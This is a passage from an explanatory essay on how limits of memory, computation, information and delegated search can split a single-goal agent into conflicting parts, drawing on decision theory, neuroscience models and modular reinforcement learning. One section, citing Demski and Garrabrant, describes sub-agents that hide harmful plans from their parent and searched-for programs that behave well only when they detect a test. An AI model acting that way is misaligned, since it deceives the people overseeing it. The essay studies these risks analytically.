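4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. So he should plan to exit one time in three.

At the junction, the difficulty returns. A driver who follows this plan reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of the junctions he meets are first junctions. Suppose he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first one, and considers using a new value of p for the rest of the journey. From the first junction, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Overall, it is worth

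3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

Keeping p at 2/3 gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives 1.8, so he seems to gain by exiting twice as often as he planned. But if he always used p = 1/3, he would average only 1 per trip.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy to survive this kind of reconsideration is continuing with probability 4/9. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* calculates that this policy is worth about 1.19, less than the original plan. The man in the bar and the man at the junction therefore favour different policies, although both rank home above the motel and the motel above the disastrous area. They disagree only about how to act, unlike the selves of an agent with present bias, who have conflicting ends.

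### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider at the two stages, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one junction "can determine the action only there". But in the calculation that favoured p = 1/3, he could also change what he would do at the next junction.

Suppose instead he assumes that he will follow the plan at the other junction, whatever he does now. Exiting is worth 4 at the second junction and nothing at the first, so its expected value is 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first junction, he has a one in three chance of getting home and a two in three chance of ending up at the motel, so continuing there is worth 2 on average. Continuing from the second is worth 1, so the expected value of continuing is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two options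 have the same expected value, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, states as a general rule that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove a similar result. Raising p very slightly changes the plan's value by the sum of the effects at each junction, weighted by how often the driver gets there. If continuing looked better than exiting from where he is now, that sum would be positive, and a slightly higher p would have been a better plan from the start.

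Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he may soon face identical circumstances. Someone who exits now because of a clever argument would presumably find it just as convincing at the next junction. They agree that he should commit to the original plan, as a resolute chooser would, but they dispute that there is only one correct way for him to reason if he reconsiders.

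A driver who expects to reason the same way at both junctions can still avoid the conflict by forming his beliefs differently. He gives each complete trip the probability it had when he was in the bar, and divides that probability equally among the junctions on the trip. At a junction, any policy is then worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, so 2/3 is still best. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies both ways of keeping to a plan. One combines beliefs that count visits to junctions with causal decision theory, in which the agent assumes it will act as planned everywhere else. The other combines beliefs divided in this way with evidential decision theory, in which the agent assumes it will make the same change in every situation it cannot tell apart from the current one.

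Mixing the two approaches can lose an agent money. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, chance decides whether an agent makes one stop or two, with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell the stops apart. An agent with divided beliefs gives probability 1/2 to being on a one-stop trip and 1/4 to each stop of a two-stop trip. At every stop, someone offers it a bet that wins $1.10 on a one-stop trip and loses $1 on a two-stop trip. Each bet looks good by itself, but on a two-stop trip the agent accepts twice, so overall it faces an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. An agent that counts visits gives each stop probability 1/3 and refuses the bet. An agent with divided beliefs also refuses if it realises that it will accept at every stop or at none.

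So a forgetful agent with one goal need not disagree with itself. The driver disagrees with himself only when his beliefs about where he is do not fit his assumption about what he controls.

### Parts that share a goal and still do badly

Piccione and Rubinstein report a 1957 interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell in which forgetting doesn't require anyone's memory to fail. The decision-maker is an organisation whose members have the same interests but act at different times. The members may be unable to communicate, or the organisation may need to keep their instructions simple. The driver's selves are then like two employees following the same instructions.

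Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that decision problems should always give each junction on a route its own decision-maker. In his version, two agents of the driver are equally likely to face the first junction, and neither knows which one it faces. If both follow the same policy, the only stable one is to continue with probability 2/3. But another stable arrangement is for one agent always to exit and the other always to continue. The payoff is then 0 if the exiting agent comes first and 4 otherwise, for an average of 2, so two agents that behave differently would do much better than two identical ones. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that this payoff is impossible in the original problem, where the driver cannot tell which of the two agents he is.

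Stability also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a drive past three identical junctions. The third exit is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and the earlier exits are worth nothing, so a policy of continuing with probability p at each junction is worth 10p²(1 − p) + p³. The best policy is p = 20/27 (about 0.74), which is worth about 1.83. Always exiting is also stable, even though it is worth 0. A driver with this policy knows that he is at the first junction, and if he continues just this once, he will exit at the second and still get nothing. His selves at the different junctions agree about what to do, but each has to take the others' behaviour as given.

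Such plans matter in practice because finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means a fast general method for it would also solve a very large class of difficult problems quickly. Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for plans that the agent could not improve by changing only its present choice. These correspond to points where, to a first approximation, no small change in the probabilities raises the plan's value. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses how hard it is to find similar solutions when there are several forgetful players.

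The 2026 experiments covered 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished only on tiny ones. The fastest methods for finding stable plans belong to a family called regret matching, in which each decision point keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. These methods were often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods, and the plans they found were at least as good. The decision points can thus adjust their choices separately and still reach a stable plan together, because they all use the same measure of success.

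### When a limited system works best with parts that disagree

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents that are in conflict. Natural selection therefore need not remove internal conflict, even though an animal whose parts work against each other may seem less well adapted than one that decides smoothly. Such conflict can emerge inside a collective even if selection acts only on the collective as a whole. The finding does not imply that most optimal systems are divided.

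A small example shows how a limit on communication can favour parts with different standards. An animal has food to the east and water to the west, and can reach only one. There are 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of each, all equally likely, and a unit of food is worth the same as a unit of water. One detector measures the food and another measures the water, but each can send the legs only one of two signals, "plenty" or "little". The legs follow whichever fixed rule makes the best use of the signals.

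| Food detector signals "plenty" from | Water detector signals "plenty" from | Average amount obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2.875 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.875 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.0625 |
| Legs compare exact amounts | Legs compare exact amounts | 3.125 |

Although food and water matter equally, the animal does better if the detectors apply different standards. In the arrangement that averages 3.0625, the food detector signals "little" at 2 units, while the water detector signals "plenty" at 2 units. The legs go west if only the water detector signals "plenty", and east otherwise. No arrangement with two signals per detector has a higher average, because all of them make at least one mistake. This one makes only the smallest possible mistake, which is to go to the food when there are 3 units of food and 4 of water.

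An observer could describe the detectors as two advocates, each arguing for its own resource by its own standard, or as parts of a code in which "plenty" means at least 3 from one detector and at least 2 from the other. As long as the standards are fixed, both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and the code involves no conflict.

Suppose the detectors could change their signals, and the water detector learned to send whatever signal brought the animal to water most often. It would always signal "plenty", and the animal's average would fall to 3. If the food detector did the same for food, the animal would always go east and average only 2.5. A detector that exaggerates like this has its own objective and harms the animal as a whole. In the optimal arrangement, each detector measures one resource and reports it accurately, so calling it selfish adds little.

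The significance of a proof that an optimal system contains conflicting agents therefore depends on what counts as an agent. If being selfish only means responding to one's own input, then ordinary specialised components qualify. The claim about evolution would still explain why animals contain parts that look opposed, but it would not show that natural selection produces parts with preferences of their own.

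### Mistakes that an optimal system repeats

In *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, Livnat and Pippenger (2008) call the animal's choice of 3 units of food over 4 of water a systematic mistake. Such mistakes are repeatable and predictable within a given organism, and do not come from uncertainty or lack of information. The animal's water detector has measured the 4 units correctly, but the legs never receive the exact number.

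Livnat and Pippenger analysed networks with many components, as brains have many neurons. They proved that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, the best possible decision-makers make systematic mistakes. This result is much broader than the claim about conflicting agents, and it weakens a common reason for believing in subagents. Repeatedly making the same bad choice may be the best that a limited brain can do, and need not mean that part of the person wanted it.

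Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions* describes a related result by the economist Yuval Salant, who studied how automata, simple model machines with limited memory, choose one item from a list. Any automaton with less memory than rational choice requires has some bias. The requirement is easy to meet with a few items but hard with 20 or 30. Salant's automata have no parts with different preferences, so limited memory can produce biased choices without internal conflict.

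Limited processing power can also divide a system into specialists that never oppose each other. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) uses a single principle to find the best way to organise units with limited resources. Each unit gets its own region of the problem, depending on its limits. One unit might handle foraging in woodland and another on open ground. They may use different rules, but they don't conflict if only one of them is in charge in any given place.

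The essay *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that such specialists may become optimisers that search for good actions by themselves when an important fact about the surroundings becomes known late, each possibility calls for very different calculations, and there is little time left. For example, an animal may learn only at dusk whether a predator is near. If it had plenty of time, it could use one general process to work out what to do in either case. If it has to act at once, it may need separate processes for hiding and for feeding. A modular design may also have advantages when parts can break or the surroundings change. On this account, the two processes conflict only if both still influence the animal after it has learned whether the predator is there.

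### What one part knows and another does not

Parts can also differ in what they know, which is usually easy to deal with if they have the same ends. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a battlefield on which one officer can see the enemy and another controls the artillery. The first may be unable to describe the enemy's position, but he can send a message about whether to fire. Because both want the same result, the artillery officer can do as the message says.

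*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) studies a harder case. It models the brain as an organisation whose systems differ in how far ahead they look as well as in what they know. A far-sighted system has to regulate the person's consumption, but only a short-sighted system knows how much the person would enjoy consuming today. The far-sighted system therefore cannot rely on what the short-sighted one reports. The best arrangement includes a rule that lets the person consume more today only if they also work more today.

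An example with invented numbers shows why such a rule helps. Suppose a second drink this evening is worth 4 on a day of strong craving and 2 on an ordinary day, and that the two kinds of day are equally likely. The drink also leaves the person worse off by 3 tomorrow, which the short-sighted system ignores. The far-sighted system would like to allow the drink on days of strong craving, for a net gain of 1, and forbid it on ordinary days, to avoid a net loss of 1. But if it asks the short-sighted system what kind of day it is, the short-sighted system will always report a strong craving.

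The far-sighted system can instead attach a chore to the second drink. The chore costs 3 in discomfort this evening and saves 2.5 tomorrow. On a day of strong craving, the short-sighted system accepts, because 4 − 3 = 1. On an ordinary day it declines, because 2 − 3 = −1. The results for the person are:

| Arrangement | Strong craving | Ordinary day | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always allow the drink | 1 | −1 | 0 |
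| Never allow it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow it with a chore | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Far-sighted system can observe the craving | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The chore gets the short-sighted system to reveal what it knows, but halves the possible gain. Imposing this chore on herself is the best the person can do while one system has information that the other needs, though it seems pointless to an observer.

These systems conflict because they have different ends, since one of them ignores the future. Private information doesn't cause the conflict, but it prevents the far-sighted system from simply overruling the other. Brocas and Carrillo base the difference in time horizons on evidence from neuroscience rather than deriving it from a single purpose. Their model therefore explains why a conflict persists and what form it takes, but not why a brain that evolution shaped for reproductive success would include a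 system that ignores the future. Limited computation might be part of the reason, since working out distant consequences takes effort.

### Searching for solutions and finding agents

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how an agent that began with only one goal can develop conflicting goals. It uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of remaining a unified agent, without subsystems that work against the agent or each other.

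An agent that wants to save the world may need money, and may spend much of its time thinking about how to get it. Suppose it creates a sub-agent that cares only about making money. The two agents now have different goals, and the sub-agent might propose plans that look like ordinary business but destroy the world for slightly more profit. If one plan earns 10 and does no harm, and another earns 12 but destroys something the whole agent values at 50, the sub-agent will recommend the second, even if it knows about the harm.

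The agent could instead give the sub-agent its complete goal, but then the sub-agent would have to consider everything the agent cares about, which delegating was meant to avoid. The agent could also check each plan before approving it. This works if detecting harm is easier than finding a good plan. Otherwise, the agent faces Brocas and Carrillo's problem, in which the sub-agent knows more about its plans than the agent does and has a reason to hide the harm they would do.

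An agent can also create such a sub-agent by accident. Much of optimisation means searching through many candidates and keeping the one that scores best, without understanding how it works. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the candidates are varied enough to include agents, the search may return an agent whose aims may not match the purpose of the search. For example, a company might test thousands of programs for running a warehouse and keep the one that ships the most orders. The test reveals little about why a program ships orders. A program that aims at something else still has a reason to ship them during the test, because that gets it selected.

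Tests are therefore more informative when the program cannot tell that it is being tested. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which installed software in some diesel cars to detect emissions tests. They add that an AI system under test must also forget whether it has been in a simulation before, or it could work out whether it is in one now. In the earlier example, forgetting gave the driver a reason to doubt his own plan, but here a designer uses it deliberately to stop a part from behaving well only while someone is checking.

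Demski and Garrabrant offer a conceptual argument, not a theorem. They identify a risk that arises whenever an agent searches among candidates that might themselves be agents, but do not estimate how often it occurs. Still, of the four arguments, only theirs explains how a single goal could produce conflicting ends. The detectors acquire different standards but still serve the animal, and Brocas and Carrillo's systems have different ends from the beginning.

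| Limit | Ends of the parts at the start | What creates or sustains the conflict | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | The same | Beliefs about the present junction do not fit assumptions about control | A record of past junctions, or matching assumptions |
| Computation | One purpose for the whole | Parts respond to different inputs by different standards | More detailed signals |
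| Private information | Different time horizons | One part can gain by misreporting what it knows | Direct access to the information |
| Delegated search | One goal | A new part has a narrower or different goal | Selecting parts by their aims, or not delegating |

### An agent without these limits

Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent with none of these problems, a video-game player called Alexei who can hold every possible game in his mind at once. Because he is outside the game, he never has to think about himself or the processes in his own head, and he can treat himself as a single indivisible thing.

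The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed AIXI, the mathematical model of such a player. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. Before each action, it discards the programs that do not match everything it has seen and done so far. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed final date, assuming that its later choices will also be the best ones.

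Each part of this procedure removes a possible source of conflict. AIXI uses its whole history, so it always knows how many junctions it has passed. A single calculation uses all the observations, so no part has information that another lacks. AIXI also works out the best action itself, so it doesn't need to adopt a simpler goal, and it doesn't need subagents because dividing up the work would save it nothing.

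AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Any physical agent is smaller than its world and has to do without a complete model of it. How much this matters depends on the task. If the absent-minded driver could make a pencil mark on his dashboard at the first junction, he would get home every time and receive the full payoff of 4, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein have to rule out such aids. The animal with two detectors is also close to perfect. It would always choose correctly if it had a third signal for water that separated 4 units from 2 or 3.

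## How the environment sets parts of an agent against each other

Whether an agent's parts disagree depends on its surroundings as well as on its own limits in memory, computation and information. In the animal with separate processes for finding food and water, both processes recommend going east if berries and a pond both lie three steps east. If the pond lies three steps west instead, they recommend opposite steps, although neither process's standard has changed.

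Layouts in between delay the disagreement. Suppose the berries are three steps north and three steps east, the pond is three steps north and three steps west, and the animal cannot move diagonally. Every step north brings it closer to both, so both processes will accept going north for the first three steps and disagree only about the fourth.

Distance can also let a weak need win over a strong one. Suppose a reward loses a fifth of its value for every step between it and the animal. A drink worth 10 that is six steps away then counts for about 2.6, and a bite of food worth 4 that is one step away counts for 3.2. The essay *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* reports a similar pattern in a simulated agent built from subagents. The agent responds both to how near a goal is and to how much a subagent values it, so a weak subagent can steer the agent if its goal is always close by.

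Distance would not matter if there were ponds in every direction, because going east would then also lead to water. This kind of conflict therefore requires scarcity, and it also requires the parts to share one body. An ant colony can send some workers to food and others to water, but a single animal can't go to both at once. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* points out that a household robot has the same problem, since it has to charge itself, control its temperature, replace its parts and do the housework.

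The surroundings can also change. In *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, a simulated animal with several competing drives lived in an arena where the best area for regulating its temperature shrank from a large region to a thin strip along one edge. The animal followed the shrinking area without neglecting any of its drives. Changes that the agent doesn't notice are harder to handle. If the pond has dried up and the animal doesn't know it, a part that keeps pulling it elsewhere may be useful.

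### Four needs in four corners

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared divided and undivided agents in an environment where the resources they needed were in different places. The agents used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each agent was a simulated animal on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different corner. The animal had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had an ideal value of 5. At each step, every level rose by the amount of its resource at the animal's new position and fell by 0.004. The animal started in the middle of the grid and could see only the three-by-three patch around it. It had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were running down.

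The researchers built two learners with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. The unitary learner (machine-learning papers call it monolithic) was one network with one reward. If h₁ to h₄ are the four levels, its total need was

D = √[(5 − h₁)⁴ + (5 − h₂)⁴ + (5 − h₃)⁴ + (5 − h₄)⁴],

and its reward for a step was the amount by which D fell. The modular learner had four smaller networks, one for each need. Each of them received the same information as the unitary learner, but network i earned a reward only when its own need fell, which was

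Dᵢ = √[(5 − hᵢ)⁴] = (5 − hᵢ)².

Each network estimated the value of a step in each direction, meaning the expected reward from that step plus the discounted value of later rewards. The modular agent added the four networks' values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total.

Learners of this kind usually begin with a period of mostly random moves, because a learner that always makes the move that looks best may never find a better one. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from one step to 10,000. The unitary learner did better with longer periods. With a period of one step, the modular learner did at least as well as the best unitary learners. Both kept making about one move in a hundred at random. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that disagreement among the modules takes the place of random moves. When hunger is strongest, the animal goes to the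 food corner, and the thirst module learns about places that its own preferences would never have led the animal to visit.

At step 15,000, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value that neither learner had met before. The modular learner kept the other three levels steady. The unitary learner let them drift and showed no clear recovery. It had also taken longer to stabilise in the first half of its life, after overshooting the ideal levels.

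The same researchers extended the comparison in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They simulated a variety of environments, including some that changed over time, and varied the number of needs. The modular agents again explored on their own, coped better with change, and remained good at keeping their levels steady as the number of conflicting needs grew. Further analysis suggested that the last two advantages came from the built-in exploration and a more efficient representation of the problem. The study proposes that the same principles may explain why people have often described themselves as having several selves.

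### How much of the advantage comes from being divided

The two learners in the 2022 experiment differed in more than their structure, because their reward formulas do not add up to the same goal. Suppose one level is 3 below its ideal, another is 1 below, and the other two are perfect:

| Improvement | Unitary learner's reward | Sum of the modules' rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The larger shortfall falls from 3 to 2 | √82 − √17 ≈ 4.93 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
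| The smaller shortfall falls from 1 to 0 | √82 − √81 ≈ 0.06 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Unlike the modular learner, the unitary learner has almost no reason to attend to a small need while a large one remains. The researchers judged both by the total distance of the four levels from their ideals, which counts small shortfalls in full.

This difference matters most in the test with the fixed level. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its ideal, which adds a constant 50,625 under the unitary learner's square root. Suppose another level improves from 2 below its ideal to 1 below, with the remaining two perfect. If the first level were also perfect, the unitary learner's reward for that improvement would be 3. With the first level stuck at 20, the published formula gives a reward of √50,641 − √50,626, or about 0.03, while the corresponding module still receives 3. So the unitary learner may have neglected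 its other needs because its reward for meeting them had almost disappeared. Giving it the sum of the four modules' rewards would separate this effect from the effect of dividing the agent into modules.

Changing the environment can also test the explanation of the exploration result. If disagreement among the modules makes them explore, the advantage should shrink when all four resources lie in the same corner, because the modules would then mostly recommend the same steps.

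Some benefits of modularity do not depend on separate aims. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, the modules specialised in different functions within a single navigation task. The agent with more specialised modules learned to estimate its situation and control its movements better than agents with less specialised ones, and it adapted better to new versions of the task. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses agents that keep several different sets of action values and select or weight them as the task changes. Such an agent can adapt to new conditions without losing what it has learned. Variety among its parts helps, but it may come only from training them on different samples of the same experience.

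### Modules that expect to be in charge

Adding up the modules' values works well only if each module correctly predicts what the whole agent will do next. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) compared two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, for modules in an agent whose central arbitrator picks the action with the highest total value. In Q-learning, each module computes its values as if the agent will always take the best action for that module after the current step. In Sarsa, each module learns from the actions the agent actually takes. The agent reaches the best policy for the sum of the modules' rewards with Sarsa, but generally not with Q-learning.

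Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly Q-learning modules can go wrong. Suppose the animal can eat, for a reward of 10, or drink, for a reward of 5, and doing either ends the episode. It can also wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, the modules give these values:

| Action | Food module | Water module | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eat now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
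| Drink now | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait one step | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The animal waits, and because nothing has changed by the next step, it keeps waiting forever. Each module gives waiting a high value, though not its highest, because its estimate assumes that the animal will take that module's preferred action a moment later, and the two assumptions can't both be true.

The animal's predicament resembles that of Buridan's ass, except that this animal clearly gains more from food than from water. Laroche and colleagues add that random moves would not solve the problem. The animal gets stuck whenever the discount factor exceeds each reward's share of the total, which here means above 10/15, or about 0.67. With a factor of 0.5, waiting would score only 7.5, so the animal would eat.

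The trap can occur even when the goals are compatible. Suppose an animal has fruits two steps to its north, east and west, and a wall to its south. Walking towards one fruit takes it away from the other two. With three Q-learning modules, one for each fruit, and a discount factor of 0.9, the summed value of a step towards any fruit is 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358, while that of bumping into the wall is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. The animal therefore walks into the wall again and again, although it could have collected all three fruits.

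In both examples, the animal fails because of a false belief about control, like the absent-minded driver's belief that he was choosing for both junctions. The modules can correct this belief by learning from what the agent does. If the agent always waits, both modules will learn that waiting brings nothing, and eating will then score highest. Laroche and colleagues prove that modules which predict the whole agent's choices lead it to the best overall policy if every module has complete information about the situation.

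They also tested these methods on a game in which a character collects fruit in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. Each of the 75 places where a fruit might be had its own module. With Q-learning modules and a discount factor of 0.9, the character went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly. It also played almost perfectly with modules that predicted the whole agent's choices, even with a factor of 0.9.

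Dulberg and colleagues used Q-learning modules, so their success is a little surprising. They set the discount factor at 0.5 because that value suited the unitary learner best, and it probably also protected the modular learner from traps of this kind. A comparison at a higher discount factor might have turned out differently.

### When added votes amount to a conflict

The modules in these experiments have conflicting ends in a fairly strong sense. Each has its own reward and evaluates every step by it before the agent moves. Choices alone cannot provide this kind of evidence for subagents. Unlike a faction in a government, though, a module's only objective is to predict its own reward accurately. It can't inflate its estimates to win a vote, bargain with other modules, or block a step that it rates poorly.

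Adding the values also makes the fully trained agent very similar to an undivided one. If every module correctly predicts what the agent will do, the sum of their values for a step equals the value that a single learner would give that step if its reward were the sum of the modules' rewards. This is the weighted sum of Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights. The modular structure affects how the agent learns and what happens when some of its estimates are wrong, but once learning is complete, one utility function describes what the agent does. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use the division only for explanation, splitting an agent's reward into meaningful types to show which trade-offs led it to prefer one action to another.

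These experiments give some support to the idea that people have several selves, if a self is a process that learns about one need and judges actions by it. But the modules had no means of scheming against one another, so the experiments don't support the idea that such selves do.

A module can nevertheless dominate without acting strategically if its rewards are on a larger scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated rabbit with separate modules for finding food and avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit that added up its modules' values did noticeably worse. They compare this with Arrow's theorem and cite a proof that no method for combining modules can meet a similar list of conditions when there are three or more actions. One condition is that multiplying all of one module's values by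 the same number should make no difference. Adding values violates this condition for the same reason that Harsanyi's sum depends on the units of each subagent's utility.

Simpkins and Isbell's solution is an arbitrator with its own reward for the rabbit's overall success: 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. It learns which module to follow in each situation instead of adding up their values, so the wolf module chooses the action when the wolf is near and the food module chooses it when the wolf is far away. Rescaling the wolf module's rewards then does no harm. But someone has to define success for the rabbit as a whole, and the modules become specialist advisers to an arbitrator that already has a single standard.

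### What an undivided learner does better

The case for dividing an agent into modules is strongest when the agent has little experience. On the rabbit's five-by-five grid, a learner that tracks the rabbit, the food and the wolf together faces 25³ = 15,625 situations, while a module that ignores either the wolf or the food faces only 25² = 625. The module has much less to learn, but it also misses facts that might matter. The food module, for instance, cannot learn that a path to the food leads past the wolf.

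Laroche and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in a small game with five fruits on a five-by-five grid. A perfect player that planned its whole route did far better than one that summed separate Q-learning values for each fruit. But when they trained networks to estimate these values from only 1,000 examples, the network that had to learn the whole route did worse, because the best order for visiting five fruits is much harder to learn than the distance to each. With enough training, the whole-route network should therefore do better in this game.

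Dividing the agent can also make it too cautious. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, finds that conflict creates a trade-off between safety and efficiency in agents that explore dangerous surroundings by combining several sets of values. In the maze game, Laroche and colleagues tried modules built on the assumption that the character would move at random after the current step. These modules avoided the traps in which Q-learning modules get stuck because each is built as if it will control the agent's later moves. However, they put so much weight on avoiding the ghosts that the character often left fruit uneaten.

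### Why harmful mutations favour separate advisers

Natural selection might favour dividing an animal's decision-making among separate modules for reasons unrelated to learning. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, compare two ways of arranging an animal's decisions. In the modular arrangement, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and a third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own preferred action. In the unitary arrangement, all three modules are connected and together produce one action.

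Every module starts out favouring the best action, but mutations occasionally damage one, and offspring inherit the damage. In the unitary animal, every harmful mutation affects behaviour, because every module influences the result. In the modular animal, many mutations have no effect, because the animal acts wrongly only if at least two of its modules are damaged. If one adviser is damaged, the deciding module still favours the right action and follows the other adviser. If the deciding module is damaged, both advisers still recommend the right action, so it has no worse option to choose.

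Bisin and Iantchev prove three results about populations of such animals:

- In a stable environment, the modular population grows faster in the long run, even if the modular arrangement saves no energy.
- If the environment fluctuates slightly, and only the unitary animals notice, the modular population still grows faster as long as its responses are precise enough. If they are very imprecise, the unitary population grows faster.
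- If the environment fluctuates in this way and some mutations are helpful in the changed conditions, a substantial part of the modular population has conflicting advisers, and some of its members choose actions that are wrong for the present conditions.

The second result relies on Bisin and Iantchev's assumption that the unitary animal can respond to smaller changes, but that its many connections use more energy. They support this with an estimate that signalling between neurons accounts for more than three quarters of the brain's energy use.

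The first result follows almost directly from the assumption about mutations. For any given amount of damage, the modular animal survives and reproduces at least as well as the unitary one, and sometimes better, so its population is bound to grow faster. Its protection comes from having a spare adviser. A unitary brain with some built-in tolerance for damage might do equally well, but the model excludes this possibility by assuming that every mutation in a unitary brain has an effect.

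In a stable environment, disagreement is thus a harmless side effect. In a numerical example from Bisin and Iantchev, the modules of 63 per cent of the animals come to disagree, but only about one animal in a thousand chooses the wrong action. Any difference among the three modules counts as disagreement, so the 63 per cent includes animals whose two advisers agree with each other but differ from the deciding module.

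### Disagreement as insurance

Varied behaviour can help a lineage survive, however, when conditions fluctuate and the animals cannot tell. Suppose wet and dry generations alternate, and an animal leaves 2 offspring if its behaviour suits the conditions and 0.4 on average if it doesn't. A lineage that always behaves as if conditions were wet multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 every two generations and dies out. A lineage in which half of each generation behaves each way multiplies by 1.2 per generation, or 1.44 every two, and grows.

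In Bisin and Iantchev's model, conflict between an animal's modules is a source of such variety. When conditions change, animals whose modules disagree may already be behaving correctly, or may need fewer mutations to do so. In the numerical example, the proportion of animals with conflicting modules rises to 78 per cent when conditions alternate every generation. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the population choose the wrong action in each generation.

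But the insurance benefits the lineage, not necessarily the animal. Some animals in the example have one module with the right policy for the first set of conditions and another with the right policy for the second, yet they take an intermediate action that is wrong in both. Such an animal would do better with anything that could recognise which conditions it faced. The population could also get its insurance without internal conflict if its members differed from one another and each was undivided.

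The advisers also may not have conflicting goals. Each has a preferred action, but the model doesn't specify a goal that the action serves. This argument, like Livnat and Pippenger's, depends on a minimal notion of an agent. It explains why parts might recommend different actions but not why they would want different things.

This limits how well the model can explain temptation. Bisin and Iantchev regard it as an evolutionary justification for models with a planner and a doer, and show that their arrangement can approximate Thaler and Shefrin's by interpreting the two advisers as different levels of self-control. The results about mutation do not imply that advisers would differ in this way, so the doer's short-sightedness still needs another explanation.

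Simulations of organisms that must manage both hunger and thirst give some support to the modular arrangement. Bisin and Iantchev describe a 1994 study by Angelo Cangelosi, Domenico Parisi and Stefano Nolfi, in which artificial organisms had to eat when hungry and drink when thirsty to survive. The researchers let the structure of the organisms' neural networks evolve. The best adapted organisms had a food module, a water module, and a motivational module that activated one or the other, which settled any conflict between the two needs before it affected movement.

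### Other evolutionary explanations

Bisin and Iantchev compare their model with two earlier economic theories that also derive several selves from natural selection. In one, published in 2006 by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, internal conflict benefits an agent because its cognitive limits prevent it from observing the state of its environment perfectly. All agents in the same situation still make the same choice. In Bisin and Iantchev's model, conflict can appear even when the environment is perfectly stable, and when fluctuations go undetected, it makes agents in the same situation behave differently.

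Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proposed in 2005 that selves with different preferences arose in response to particular choices that our ancestors faced. Bisin and Iantchev point out that, under this theory, the selves did not conflict in the environment where their preferences evolved. They conflict today because people have kept those preferences but now live in different conditions. For example, a taste for taking food immediately may have caused no trouble where food spoiled quickly, but it does where people can store food and save for retirement.

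These theories make different predictions. If conflict exists because people cannot observe the state of the world, better information should make it less useful. If it is a remnant of ancestral conditions, returning to similar conditions should remove it, but better information about today's world may not. If it comes from accumulated mutations, relatives should tend to share particular conflicts, and some conflict should remain even in conditions that never change. All of these predictions are hard to test in people because nobody can observe their ancestral environment directly, so simulated populations would be a more practical place to start.

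### Signals, haste and separate routines

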